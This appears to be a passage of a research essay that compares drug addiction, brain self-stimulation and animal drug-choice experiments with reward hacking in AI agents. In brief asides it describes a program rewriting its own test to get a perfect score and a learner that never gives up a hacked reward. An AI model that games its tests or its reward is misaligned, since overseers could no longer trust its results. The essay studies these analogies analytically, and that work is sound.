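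Showing that distress increases drug use does little to separate the two accounts, because Robinson and Berridge also expect stress to raise "wanting". The better test is whether people pursue a drug more strongly than they expect it to be worth. Hogarth's account has trouble explaining the cocaine users who preferred a button they called worthless, though pressing a button for a tiny dose is very different from severe addiction. However, *Does compulsion explain addiction?* reports Hogarth's argument that the effects of drug cues don't increase with the severity of addiction. If he is right, that is a serious problem for a theory that explains addiction by growing reactions to cues. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which craving or stronger reactions to cues predict relapse, which is relevant but doesn't directly answer him.

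Researchers are still arguing about habit. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* questions any strict division between habitual and goal-directed brain systems because the two overlap. Ersche (2024) defends the habit account in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, and Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continue the exchange in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. I suspect each account is right about some drug use, and both may be right about the same person at different times.

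### What an addicted person is maximizing

Suppose a man has learned that a drug is worth 1 to him and an evening with his family is worth 1.5. When κ is 1, he goes home. If his system is sensitized and a drug cue raises κ to 2, the pull of the drug becomes 2 and he takes it, but it gives him the same pleasure of 1 as before. Once the cue is gone, he again judges that he should have gone home. He hasn't maximized his pleasure or done what he would choose on reflection, and he may know it at the time.

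In Redish's model the addict overestimates the drug's value, whereas in incentive-sensitization theory he can estimate it accurately and still act against that estimate. Robinson and Berridge call the result a motivational compulsion. It influences people's choices rather than overriding them, and people can often resist it, but they may have to do so very many times. Someone with a 99% chance of resisting each urge has only about a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row.

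If the theory is right, it is misleading to describe such a person as an agent that has found a way to get maximum reward and sensibly takes it. That description fits the agent in Africa and Ting's proof, and it is close to Kiefer's picture of drug use as short-sighted rationality. It also fits Hogarth's account better than it fits incentive sensitization, since a distressed person may be choosing what they expect to bring the most relief at that moment. If habit is responsible, the person may not be weighing rewards at all.

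Drug use can still count as reward tampering on any of these accounts, but the harm doesn't have to come from successfully getting reward. A program that rewrites its own test can get a perfect score, while a person with a sensitized "wanting" system may pursue a drug for years without enjoying it any more than at the start.

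## Patients with brain electrodes and patients on dopamine drugs

Unlike rats, people can describe what electrical stimulation of their brains feels like. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that doctors at Tulane University in New Orleans began putting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950 and stimulated about 100 people over three decades. They first used the current to treat schizophrenia and later tried it for other conditions. The psychiatrist Robert Heath led the work and gave some of his patients a button to stimulate themselves.

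### What Heath's patients pressed for

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two of these patients and reported that patients will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, seems to describe one of the two in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly, and could operate a small stimulator himself. He said the button for his septal region made him feel "good", but it never brought him to orgasm, and he became impatient and anxious.

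The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. Heath wrote about him in two papers in 1972, one with Charles Moan. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested whenever Heath's team took the button away.

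Pressing 1,200 times in three hours is about one press every nine seconds. That is twice the rate of Olds's rats with electrodes near the front of the forebrain, but less than a tenth of the rate he often saw at the back of the hypothalamus. The comparison is rough, partly because Heath's "septal region" was larger than the name suggests. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that the region included parts of the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. In 1964 Heath reported that stimulating this region had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but brought none to orgasm.

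### How the abuses weaken the evidence

Heath used B-19 to test whether brain stimulation could make a gay man heterosexual. Heath showed him a pornographic film, hired a prostitute, and stimulated B-19's brain while he and the prostitute had sex. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he felt free to refuse.

Heath's group also published an experiment in *Science* in 1963 on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers gave him a lever and a button and kept changing which electrodes these controls activated. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that the researchers did not report that the man consented to the experiment or understood its purpose. Heath also tested LSD and another drug, bulbocapnine, on Black prisoners who did not know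 what they were getting, according to proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018). He allegedly did this for the CIA, but the evidence for the agency's involvement is thin, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports finding no reliable reference for it.

These abuses make the patients' reports hard to trust. A man in custody has good reason to tell his doctor what the doctor hopes to hear, and Heath both ran the experiments and interpreted the results. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. Without a control such as Olds and Milner's half hour with no current, Heath could not rule out that some of B-19's presses came from boredom, curiosity or a wish to please.

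Most of Heath's patients came from the back wards of a state mental hospital, so their responses are also weak evidence of how healthy people would respond. Heath later told interviewers that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good, and that the current has a big effect only when they are depressed.

### A woman who used her stimulator all day

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure that relays sensation to the rest of the brain. Doctors had implanted the electrode to treat chronic pain and had given her a dial to control the strength of the current.

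Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the stimulator on at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. Like Heath's patients, she didn't reach orgasm this way. At the worst stage she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial and continued despite several episodes of an abnormally fast heartbeat. Over the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was at times almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks reprints the key passage of the case report.

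Portenoy and colleagues found that the left side of the patient's body became weak and lost sensation while the current was on. Her verbal abilities got worse and her stress hormone levels rose. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

If health is the standard, this is a clear case of reward tampering by a living person. She could eat, rest and see her family at any time, unlike the rats that had to choose between food and current in one short session. She also tampered with the stimulator to try to get more current than it allowed. But she is only one patient, and an unusual one. *The Erotic Button*, a later retelling, says she had a history of alcohol abuse and was taking methadone for her pain.

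Her behaviour also bears on the claim that living agents can stop for reasons of their own. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. Kiefer's pure reinforcement learner would have no reason to ask for this. She evidently had one, which gives some support to his view that people are different, though it wasn't enough to make her stop. A simpler explanation is that she valued the current less when the urge was weak, and at those times tried to limit her later use. A program whose preferences changed over time could do the same.

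### Did the patients feel pleasure?

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Kent Berridge reread the records of B-19 and concluded, according to Gizmodo, that B-19 had enjoyed himself less than his pressing suggested. On this reading, the current mainly produced "wanting", and each press made him want to press again. If a press had brought great pleasure, one might have expected him to enjoy it for longer than nine seconds before pressing again.

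One weakness of that argument is that people also reach for another peanut every few seconds while enjoying the ones they have eaten. B-19 did say the current gave him pleasure. Berridge can reply that strongly wanting something may itself feel exciting, and that a person may mistake this excitement for pleasure. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with patients' reports, since a report of pleasure no longer counts against it.

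The man with narcolepsy and the woman with the thalamic electrode fit Berridge's reading better. He kept pressing a button that left him impatient, and her sensations seem not to have been worth what she gave up for them. *The Erotic Button* reports Berridge's view that nobody would sign up for such an electrode on the basis of her description. But she may also have been seeking relief, since she had lived with severe pain for years. Hogarth's account, in which distress raises the expected value of a drug, could also apply to electrical stimulation.

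Stimulating some parts of the brain can make people happy. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients whose amygdala was stimulated. One laughed and said that he "could do this all day", and the other felt happier than at any time since his monitoring began. The first man also saw a green landscape and said several times how badly he wanted to go there. He seems to have felt pleasure and longing together, so a single rewarding electrode may produce both.

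### Stimulation as a treatment

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for some movement disorders. A surgeon implants electrodes connected to a stimulator, and neurologists adjust the current while watching how the patient responds. Some patients also use it in ways they find rewarding. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case report about a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" feeling that he came to enjoy.

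Clinicians can prevent some of this because they control the settings, much as an engineer might keep a program from editing its own test. Koivuniemi and Otto describe surgical teams that look for signs such as a reflexive smile when they test an electrode, and neurologists who later watch for changes in mood and thinking. A patient who wants a stronger current normally has to ask a clinician, who can judge the request by how the stimulation affects the patient's symptoms and daily life, whereas the woman with the thalamic electrode could turn the dial herself.

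Doctors have also tried to treat addiction with brain stimulation, an idea that came partly from an accident. Kuhn and colleagues, whose case Koivuniemi and Otto describe, stimulated the nucleus accumbens of a man with an anxiety disorder. His anxiety didn't improve, but his alcohol dependence improved considerably. Stimulating a reward region could reduce the desire for a drug because the effect of a current depends on its target and frequency, and some patterns silence neurons instead of exciting them.

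Another target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in controlling movement. The 2022 review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* reports that high-frequency stimulation there made rats less motivated to take cocaine but more motivated to get food. Destroying the nucleus had similar effects, which suggests that the current works by shutting it down. The difference between cocaine and food is encouraging, because a treatment that reduced every kind of motivation would be much less useful. But another group found that when taking cocaine also brought a foot shock, only low-frequency stimulation changed how much the rats took. That matters for treatment because people with addictions usually keep using a drug despite some kind of punishment.

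### Gambling and bingeing on Parkinson's medicines

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. These medicines reach the brain's reward circuits as well as its movement circuits. Some patients who take them develop impulse control disorders, in which they compulsively gamble, shop, eat or seek sex. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) warn in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* that these disorders can cause legal and family trouble.

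Martins and colleagues found that estimates of how common the disorders are among Parkinson's patients ranged from 2.6% to 34.8%, and other studies report higher figures. Much of the variation probably comes from how researchers check for the disorders. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016) interviewed 217 patients in Shanghai and had a specialist confirm each possible case. They found nine, or about 4%. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* used a screening questionnaire, on which 42 of 90 Brazilian patients (47%) reported symptoms. Some of those patients may have had a symptom, such as sometimes eating too much, without having a disorder.

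Patients also differ in how they are affected. About 45% of those in a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, had at least one such behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Hobbyism (compulsive absorption in a hobby) | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medicines | 9.4% |
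| Pathological gambling | 4.2% |

Comparisons within a single study are more useful, because the researchers ask everyone the same questions. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg. Signs of a disorder appeared in 15.4% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the rest. If the drug caused the whole difference, it would account for about one extra case per 12 patients who took it. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found the disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist.

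A one-time survey misses people who develop a problem later or have already recovered. In a large two-year study, between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients had an impulse control disorder at any given visit, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. The same paper cites a small study at a single clinic, during which 39.1% of patients developed one. Binck and colleagues followed 156 of their patients for two years and found that the disorders became more common among those taking agonists.

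### The same person with a different signal

Starting a dopamine drug is close to a natural experiment, because the drug changes signalling in the brain while the patient's body and life history stay almost the same from the day before the first tablet to a month after it. If a person who never cared for betting starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist and loses interest after stopping it, the drug is a much better explanation than the person's body, upbringing or character.

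But doctors don't prescribe agonists at random. If they gave them more often to younger patients, for example, who are more likely to develop the disorders, the drugs would look more dangerous than they are. Binck and colleagues checked for this and found that age at diagnosis had only a minor effect, and that sex and other medicines had none.

Personality is harder to rule out. The Spanish patients with disorders were more likely to have had similar problems or an impulsive personality before they became ill. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, conclude instead that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but doesn't cause them. However, they studied patients at only one point in time, so they couldn't observe who was impulsive before treatment. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs and for a type of pituitary tumour, and patients with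 those conditions could help separate the drug's effect from that of Parkinson's disease.

The best test is whether the behaviours fade when patients take less of the drug. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking an agonist than among those still on one. Doctors probably take patients off agonists partly because of these behaviours, so former users should include many vulnerable people. Their lower rates therefore suggest that stopping helps. But the survey didn't follow the same people before and after stopping, and Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, could find only four earlier reports on how often the behaviours go away.

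Patients can find it difficult to stop taking dopamine drugs. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* warns of a withdrawal syndrome that can include anxiety and a craving for the drug. Patients may also need the medicine to move. Some take too much of it even though the excess causes involuntary movements. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* cites evidence that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus may reduce this overuse as well as improve movement.

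Taking too much of a dopamine drug for its effect on the brain is reward tampering. Gambling while on a prescribed dose is different, because the patient took the drug to help them move and then pursued an ordinary reward. The drug altered the reward signal without the patient trying to alter it. The results are therefore better evidence of how people behave once their reward signal has been altered than of whether they seek to alter it.

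The dopamine drug cases count against the idea that having a body prevents reward hacking, since patients with similar bodies behave differently on and off the drug. But about 85% of the Luxembourg patients on dopamine agonists had no sign of a disorder. This gives some support to the claim that living agents reward hack only in exceptional cases, at least at the doses doctors prescribe.

### Why gambling appeals to an agent that likes to learn

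A dopamine agonist could make gambling more attractive by weakening the brain's signal of a loss. Dopamine neurons fire less after a disappointing outcome, but the drug still stimulates the dopamine receptors, so it may partly mask the drop.

Suppose a slot machine costs €1 a play and pays out €8 one time in ten. The player gains €7 on a win and loses €1 otherwise, for an average loss of 20 cents. A learner that corrects its estimate equally for good and bad surprises will settle at about −0.20. If the drug halves every negative error, the estimate *V* settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

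$$0.1\,(7 - V) = 0.5 \times 0.9\,(V + 1)$$

This gives a *V* of about +0.45. The learner expects to gain 45 cents from a game that costs it 20 cents on average, and further play won't correct the mistake. Redish's drug term has a similar effect, but here the error comes from a medicine the patient took for another reason. The calculation only illustrates a possible mechanism, and it doesn't explain gambling by people who take no drug.

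Part of the answer may be that people find uncertain outcomes interesting. When people play for the suspense instead of the money, psychologists call their motivation intrinsic. Engineers can give an artificial agent a similar interest by adding a novelty bonus to its reward. Such an interest is usually useful. For example, a child who doesn't know which of two taps runs hot can find out by trying both, and then loses interest in them.

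A slot machine's payouts stay unpredictable however long someone plays. If a reward of 1 arrives with probability *p*, and the learner already knows *p*, the average size of its prediction error is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a certain reward and 0.5 for one that arrives half the time. An agent drawn to surprise could therefore keep playing indefinitely without learning anything more, just as curiosity-driven artificial agents can get stuck on random noise. This is proxy exploitation, because surprise is only a proxy for the chance to learn and the player's reward channel works normally.

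Parkinson's patients provide only limited evidence for this explanation. Gambling was the rarest behaviour in the European survey, and binge eating, which involves little uncertainty, was over five times as common. So agonists don't seem to act mainly through an interest in uncertain outcomes. Hobbyism is a better example of intrinsic motivation going wrong, since people usually take up a hobby for its own sake. It was more than three times as common as compulsive gambling, and more common in patients taking agonists than in those who had never taken one.

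## Laboratory choices between drugs and food, sweetness or company

A Parkinson's patient who gambles compulsively still has meals, friends and a home that compete with the slot machine, while animals in drug experiments often have little besides a lever that delivers the drug. Some rats with unlimited access to cocaine or heroin injected themselves until they died, but an experiment that offers only one reward can't show whether animals prefer it to others. To test that, researchers add a second lever that gives something else.

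### Monkeys that chose cocaine over food

One of the first experiments of this kind had an alarming result. In 1978 Aigner and Balster let rhesus monkeys choose every 15 minutes, day and night, between 5 grams of food and an injection of 0.3 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. According to Nader and Woolverton (1991), in *Effects of increasing the magnitude of an alternative reinforcer on drug choice*, the monkeys chose cocaine almost every time, even as they grew hungrier. Aigner and Balster stopped after eight days because they feared for the monkeys' health. The monkeys got no food except what they earned, and they lost up to 10% of their weight, according to Oxford University Press' *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?*

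Unlike the rats that starved beside a stimulation lever, these monkeys had plenty of time to eat. Nader and Woolverton fed their own monkeys 100 to 120 grams a day, which these monkeys could have obtained with 20 to 24 of their 96 daily choices, at 5 grams each. They could still have taken cocaine on about three quarters of their choices. Judged by health, choosing cocaine over food was reward tampering, though the experiment ended before any monkey starved. Cocaine also suppresses appetite, so the monkeys may not have felt how much they needed food.

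The choice depended heavily on the size of the meal. Nader and Woolverton gave four monkeys a similar choice in daily sessions of up to three hours, and varied both the dose of cocaine and the number of one-gram food pellets. They kept the monkeys at about 90% of their normal weight, so they too were hungry. One monkey chose 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of cocaine nearly every time when the alternative was a single pellet, but half the time or less when it was 4 or 16 pellets. When the alternative was four pellets, another monkey chose 0.03 milligrams per kilogram on only 13% of trials, but 0.3 on nearly all of them. When it was 16 pellets, three of the four monkeys chose cocaine no more than half the time, even at higher doses.

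Aigner and Balster's monkeys might therefore have eaten more if each choice of food had brought a proper meal. Individual monkeys also differ in their choices. Aigner and Balster's monkeys chose cocaine over five pellets, but only two of Nader and Woolverton's four monkeys consistently chose the same dose over four pellets.

### Rats that preferred saccharin to cocaine

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) used rats with unlimited food and water in their home cages. Each day, 43 rats tried each of two levers twice and then chose between them eight times, ten minutes apart. One lever sent 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with saccharin.

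The rats preferred saccharin from the second day, choosing cocaine about 16% of the time on average. Including the trial presses, they took about three doses of cocaine a day, compared with about 30 in the same time when rats have only cocaine. Overall, 94% of the rats preferred saccharin.

Thirst doesn't explain the rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine, because they preferred cocaine to plain water. Saccharin's lack of calories doesn't explain it either, because another group showed the same preference for sugar water. Lenoir and colleagues raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still chose saccharin. When both rewards required eight presses instead of two, the preference for saccharin grew.

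Previous experience with cocaine made little difference. Lenoir and colleagues took 24 rats that had come to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing, then made the other lever deliver saccharin. Ten days later, only two still preferred cocaine. Another 11 rats had been able to take cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days, and their daily intake had risen from about 7 milligrams to 26. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and saccharin, none of them preferred cocaine.

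These results are hard to reconcile with Redish's model, in which a drug's value grows with every dose. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin et al., 2010) extended the test to rats that injected almost 1,300 doses of cocaine on average over six months, according to Oxford University Press. Using the numbers from Redish's simulation, 1,300 doses would raise the drug's value to just over 4, while a food reward that started out equal would stay at 1. Yet when both levers stopped delivering anything, the rats pressed more on the one that had given saccharin. Redish could reply that saccharin was worth more than 4 to begin with, or that the rats' brains had adapted to the drug. In either case, growth in the drug's value didn't determine what the rats sought.

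Cantin and colleagues also found that rats can work harder for one reward and still choose the other. When only one reward was available and the number of presses it required kept rising, rats made more presses for cocaine than for saccharin before giving up. When both were available, 24 of 29 rats preferred saccharin. How hard an animal works for a drug alone is therefore a poor guide to what it would choose. Some of Pascoli and colleagues' mice might also have chosen a sweet drink over their lever if offered one.

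### When rats chose cocaine instead

Rats return to cocaine if getting the alternative takes enough work. Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, gave rats 21 choices in a row between a sugar pellet and cocaine. Cocaine always required three lever presses, while the number required for sugar rose from one to 50. Rats mostly took sugar early in the session and cocaine later, and they took more cocaine when the dose was higher. After a day without food, male rats shifted towards sugar, but females did not. The females also failed to shift when the cocaine lever stopped delivering cocaine.

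A recent dose can also affect the choice. Freese, Durand and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-trial cocaine biases choice toward cocaine through suppression of the nondrug option*, found that giving rats cocaine shortly before a choice made them less interested in the alternative. This seems to contradict Lenoir and colleagues, whose rats switched to saccharin straight after an hour of taking cocaine, but timing may explain the difference. Rats with free access to 0.25-milligram doses wait about four minutes between them, so much of a dose had probably worn off during the ten minutes between choices in Lenoir and colleagues' experiment. Heroin, by contrast, increases appetite and makes rats more willing to take the sweet drink.

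The most serious objection to the saccharin experiments is that cocaine may lose only because it works more slowly. In Lenoir and colleagues' experiments, rats tasted saccharin less than two seconds after choosing it but took about six seconds to react visibly to cocaine. The rats still preferred saccharin when it was delayed by up to 18 seconds, but that delay may not have been long enough, because cocaine's effect on their movement peaked only after about a minute. When researchers later delayed both rewards equally, rats shifted to cocaine as the delay increased. The researchers concluded that cocaine is the larger reward and that rats turn it down because it comes later.

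It may seem odd that an equal delay could change a rat's choice. With the discount factor γ from the prediction-error equation, it couldn't, because waiting longer for both rewards shrinks their values by the same proportion. But animals' choices often fit a different formula:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *k* sets how steeply the animal discounts. Suppose *k* is 1 per second, saccharin has a size of 1 and arrives after 1 second, and cocaine has a size of 2.5 and arrives after 60 seconds. Saccharin is then worth 0.5 and cocaine 0.041. Delaying only the saccharin by 18 seconds cuts its value to 0.050, which is still higher than cocaine's. Delaying both by 60 seconds leaves saccharin at 0.016 and cocaine at 0.021, so the rat switches to cocaine.

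I chose those numbers to show that one explanation can cover both results. The real delay may be shorter, since Lenoir and colleagues cite evidence that cocaine's chemical effects in the brain peak within 4 to 20 seconds of an injection. If the explanation is right, the rats' restraint comes partly from the time a drug takes to act through the bloodstream. Their bodies would then protect them, though hardly in the way embodiment theorists have in mind, and this delay would not help against an electrode that acts almost at once.

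### Company as the alternative

Another rat's company is a more natural alternative to a drug than saccharin is. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) let rats choose between company and either methamphetamine or heroin. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (Nader, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat first learned to press a lever that opened a sliding door and gave it 60 seconds with a partner. Later it learned to press a different lever for the drug, and then it could choose between them.

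The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). Rats that already lived with other rats did the same. Venniro and colleagues had also scored the rats for signs of addiction, including how hard they worked for the drug and whether they kept taking it despite shocks. NIDA (2018) reports that the rats chose company whatever their score. They were likely to choose the drug only if the meeting was delayed or punished enough, and a rat's addiction score did not predict how much the delay or punishment affected it. In a later experiment with cocaine, described in NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021), rats again preferred company, but they began to differ when it came later or required more presses.

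How a rat stopped taking methamphetamine also affected how much it sought the drug afterwards. Two weeks after losing access, females pressed the drug lever about 38 times in half an hour, up from 25 on the first day, and males about 35 times, up from 15. Rats that had given up the drug by choosing company pressed about 20 times on both days.

Nader points out some limits of the method. The procedure was not fully automatic, because the experimenters had to put both rats back in their places by hand after every meeting. It is also unclear how to make company a larger or smaller reward, as one can with pellets, since adding more rats might not have the same effect as adding more time.

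Venniro's experiments let each rat choose between a drug and a companion. Addiction Professional calls this approach completely different from Rat Park, a famous 1970s project with which it is sometimes confused. Rat Park changed where the rats lived. Bruce Alexander and colleagues in Canada found that rats living together in a large enclosure drank less morphine solution than rats living alone in small cages. Other researchers have only partly replicated this result, and some have failed to replicate it.

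Other experiments on housing give some support to the idea behind Rat Park. Nader cites five in which rodents isolated during adolescence took more cocaine as adults than rodents raised in groups. These experiments don't show whether isolation raised cocaine use or company lowered it. Company doesn't always lower it. In an experiment by Smith that Nader describes, rats took the most cocaine when the rat beside them was also taking it, less when they were alone, and the least when their neighbour had none.

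In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) let 32 male rats choose between a drink of 20% alcohol and a short meeting with a cagemate. Twenty-eight preferred alcohol, two preferred company and two had no preference. In a second group, the researchers isolated half the rats for weeks. When company was the only reward, the isolated rats pressed for it more than twice as often as the others, but when offered both, each half chose alcohol about 96% of the time. Rats living in groups kept choosing alcohol when it required 32 presses and company required two, although they completed fewer trials.

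The meetings in the first group lasted at most 45 seconds, less than in Venniro's experiment, and the two teams used different strains of rat. Either difference might partly explain why their results differed. Augier and colleagues suggest that alcohol may interact with social reward in a way that other drugs do not.

### The minority that keeps choosing the drug

Most rats of the same strain turn down alcohol when they can have something sweet instead. *A molecular mechanism for choosing alcohol over an alternative reward* (2018) reports that only about 15% chose alcohol over a saccharin solution. According to Scientific American, four of the first 32 rats chose alcohol, and the proportion stayed stable as the researchers tested about 600. The rats that preferred alcohol chose it even when it came with a shock to the feet. *Developing neuroscience-based treatments for alcohol addiction*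 reports that they would also work harder for it than other rats.

The rats that chose alcohol had less of a protein called GAT-3 in the amygdala. GAT-3 clears away GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits neurons. When the researchers reduced GAT-3 in rats that had preferred the sweet drink, those rats switched to alcohol. This is strong evidence that the shortage can cause the preference. The researchers also found less GAT-3 in the central amygdala of people who had been dependent on alcohol than in people who had died of unrelated causes, but years of drinking could have caused that difference.

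About 15% of Wistar rats preferred alcohol when the alternative was saccharin, and 87% did when it was a cagemate. These were different groups of rats, but they were the same strain, had similar bodies and were offered the same drug, so the alternative probably explains most of the difference in preference. The 87% doesn't mean that most of those rats were addicted, because a few drinks in a test session are not compulsive use.

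Experiments with cocaine alone have found a similar minority. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats take cocaine over a long period and looked for three signs of addiction: trouble limiting their drug seeking, unusually strong motivation for the drug, and continued use despite punishment. The French science news service RTFlash reports that 17% of the rats showed all three signs, which appeared between the second and third months. These rats were also far more likely to relapse after a break.

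This 17% and the 15% that chose alcohol are not directly comparable, because they passed different tests. The cocaine rats kept taking the drug despite punishment. Venniro's rats with high addiction scores had shown similar signs, but they still chose company over heroin or methamphetamine. A rat that looks addicted when it has only a drug can therefore still give the drug up when it has a good alternative.

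The minority is sometimes large. In *Baclofen decreases compulsive alcohol drinking in rats*, 47 rats of another strain drank alcohol on and off for three weeks. The researchers then made the alcohol bitter in one test and offered saccharin beside it in another, and 23 of the rats kept drinking heavily in both. Rats' choices also depend on the drug. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) found that longer access to heroin made rats choose it over saccharin more often, whereas longer access to cocaine had made little difference.

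People who use cocaine may also respond differently from Lenoir and colleagues' rats. In one experiment described by Oxford University Press, occasional users typically chose $2 over snorting as much as 100 milligrams of cocaine. In another, regular crack smokers chose between a $5 shopping voucher and smoking a dose they had already sampled, and they almost always chose the crack when the dose was 25 or 50 milligrams. The two groups differed in both how they took the drug and how often, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Still, it would be rash to assume that a small treat could replace cocaine for most regular crack users.

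When rats can choose a good alternative to cocaine, heroin or methamphetamine, their choices give fairly good support to the claim that living agents reward hack only in exceptional cases. The claim has much less support when the alternative is poor, as it was for the hungry monkeys offered small portions of food.

### Is a rat that chooses saccharin still reward hacking?

Most rats in Lenoir and colleagues' study chose saccharin over a drug, which looks like proxy exploitation rather than tampering. Lenoir and colleagues describe very sweet drinks as supernormal stimuli, which are stronger than anything an animal's senses evolved to handle. Their example from nature is a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick at the expense of its own young because the chick's begging is so intense. They also speculate that sugary food may be partly protecting people from drug addiction while seriously harming their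 health.

The rats lost little by choosing saccharin. They could drink at most about 3 millilitres of the solution in a session, and they had plenty of ordinary food at home. They were probably no worse off than in their normal way of living, so by that test this may not be reward hacking. But they had no way of knowing that saccharin was safer than cocaine. They took the sweeter and quicker reward, and would presumably have done the same if the sweetener had been slightly poisonous but tasted identical.

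Choosing company over a drug is better evidence that an animal can leave the drug for something that is good for it. But the brain's signal for company can be triggered without any company. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats worked to stimulate neurons that had responded during time spent with young rats. A device that stimulated such neurons directly might compete with real companions as well as with drugs.

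NIDA calls the rats that kept choosing company "voluntarily abstinent". This is accurate in that the drug was still available, but it doesn't mean that the rats had reconsidered what they wanted. They went back to the drug when company was delayed or when choosing it was painful, as a simple reward maximizer would.

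## How people become addicted and how they stop

Unlike a rat that leaves a drug for a companion, people who quit a drug can often explain why. Kiefer holds that a pure reinforcement learner has no reason to give up a hacked reward, while living agents can change what they pursue. Recovery from addiction is the best available test of this claim because so many people have been addicted to something and later stopped.

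### How many users become dependent and how many recover

The most widely cited figures come from a US survey known as NESARC, whose interviewers questioned about 43,000 adults in 2001 and 2002 and saw many of them again later. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used it to estimate how many users of a drug ever become dependent on it, dependence being psychiatrists' term for addiction at the time. In *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2010), they estimated how many dependent people eventually stop meeting the criteria:

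| Drug | Users who become dependent | Dependent people who remit | Years until half have remitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 |

Three of these drugs fit the claim that living agents reward hack only in exceptional cases, but nicotine doesn't. Two thirds of its users became dependent, and most of them presumably had food, company and other pleasures within reach. The figure depends on how much someone must smoke to count as a user, and dependence is a looser standard than compulsive use. Still, smoking is a common way for healthy people to harm themselves for a drug's effect on the brain. Most of the harm comes late in life, when Heylighen's argument from natural selection gives the least reason to expect protection.

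Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, fitted curves to the remission data and found that about the same proportion of the remaining addicts quit each year, however long they had been addicted. He estimated that half of the people dependent on cocaine remit within four years, or about 16% of those still dependent each year. For alcohol, the figures are 16 years and about 4%. A steady quitting rate fits poorly with Redish's model, in which a drug's value grows with every dose, so quitting should get harder.

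But a single constant quitting rate doesn't fully fit the data. If people became dependent on cocaine at age 20 and 16% of those still dependent quit each year, only about 1% would still be dependent at 45. Heyman reports that about 5% still met the criteria for dependence well into their forties. Some people are probably much less likely than the rest to quit in any given year.

### Whom the surveys miss

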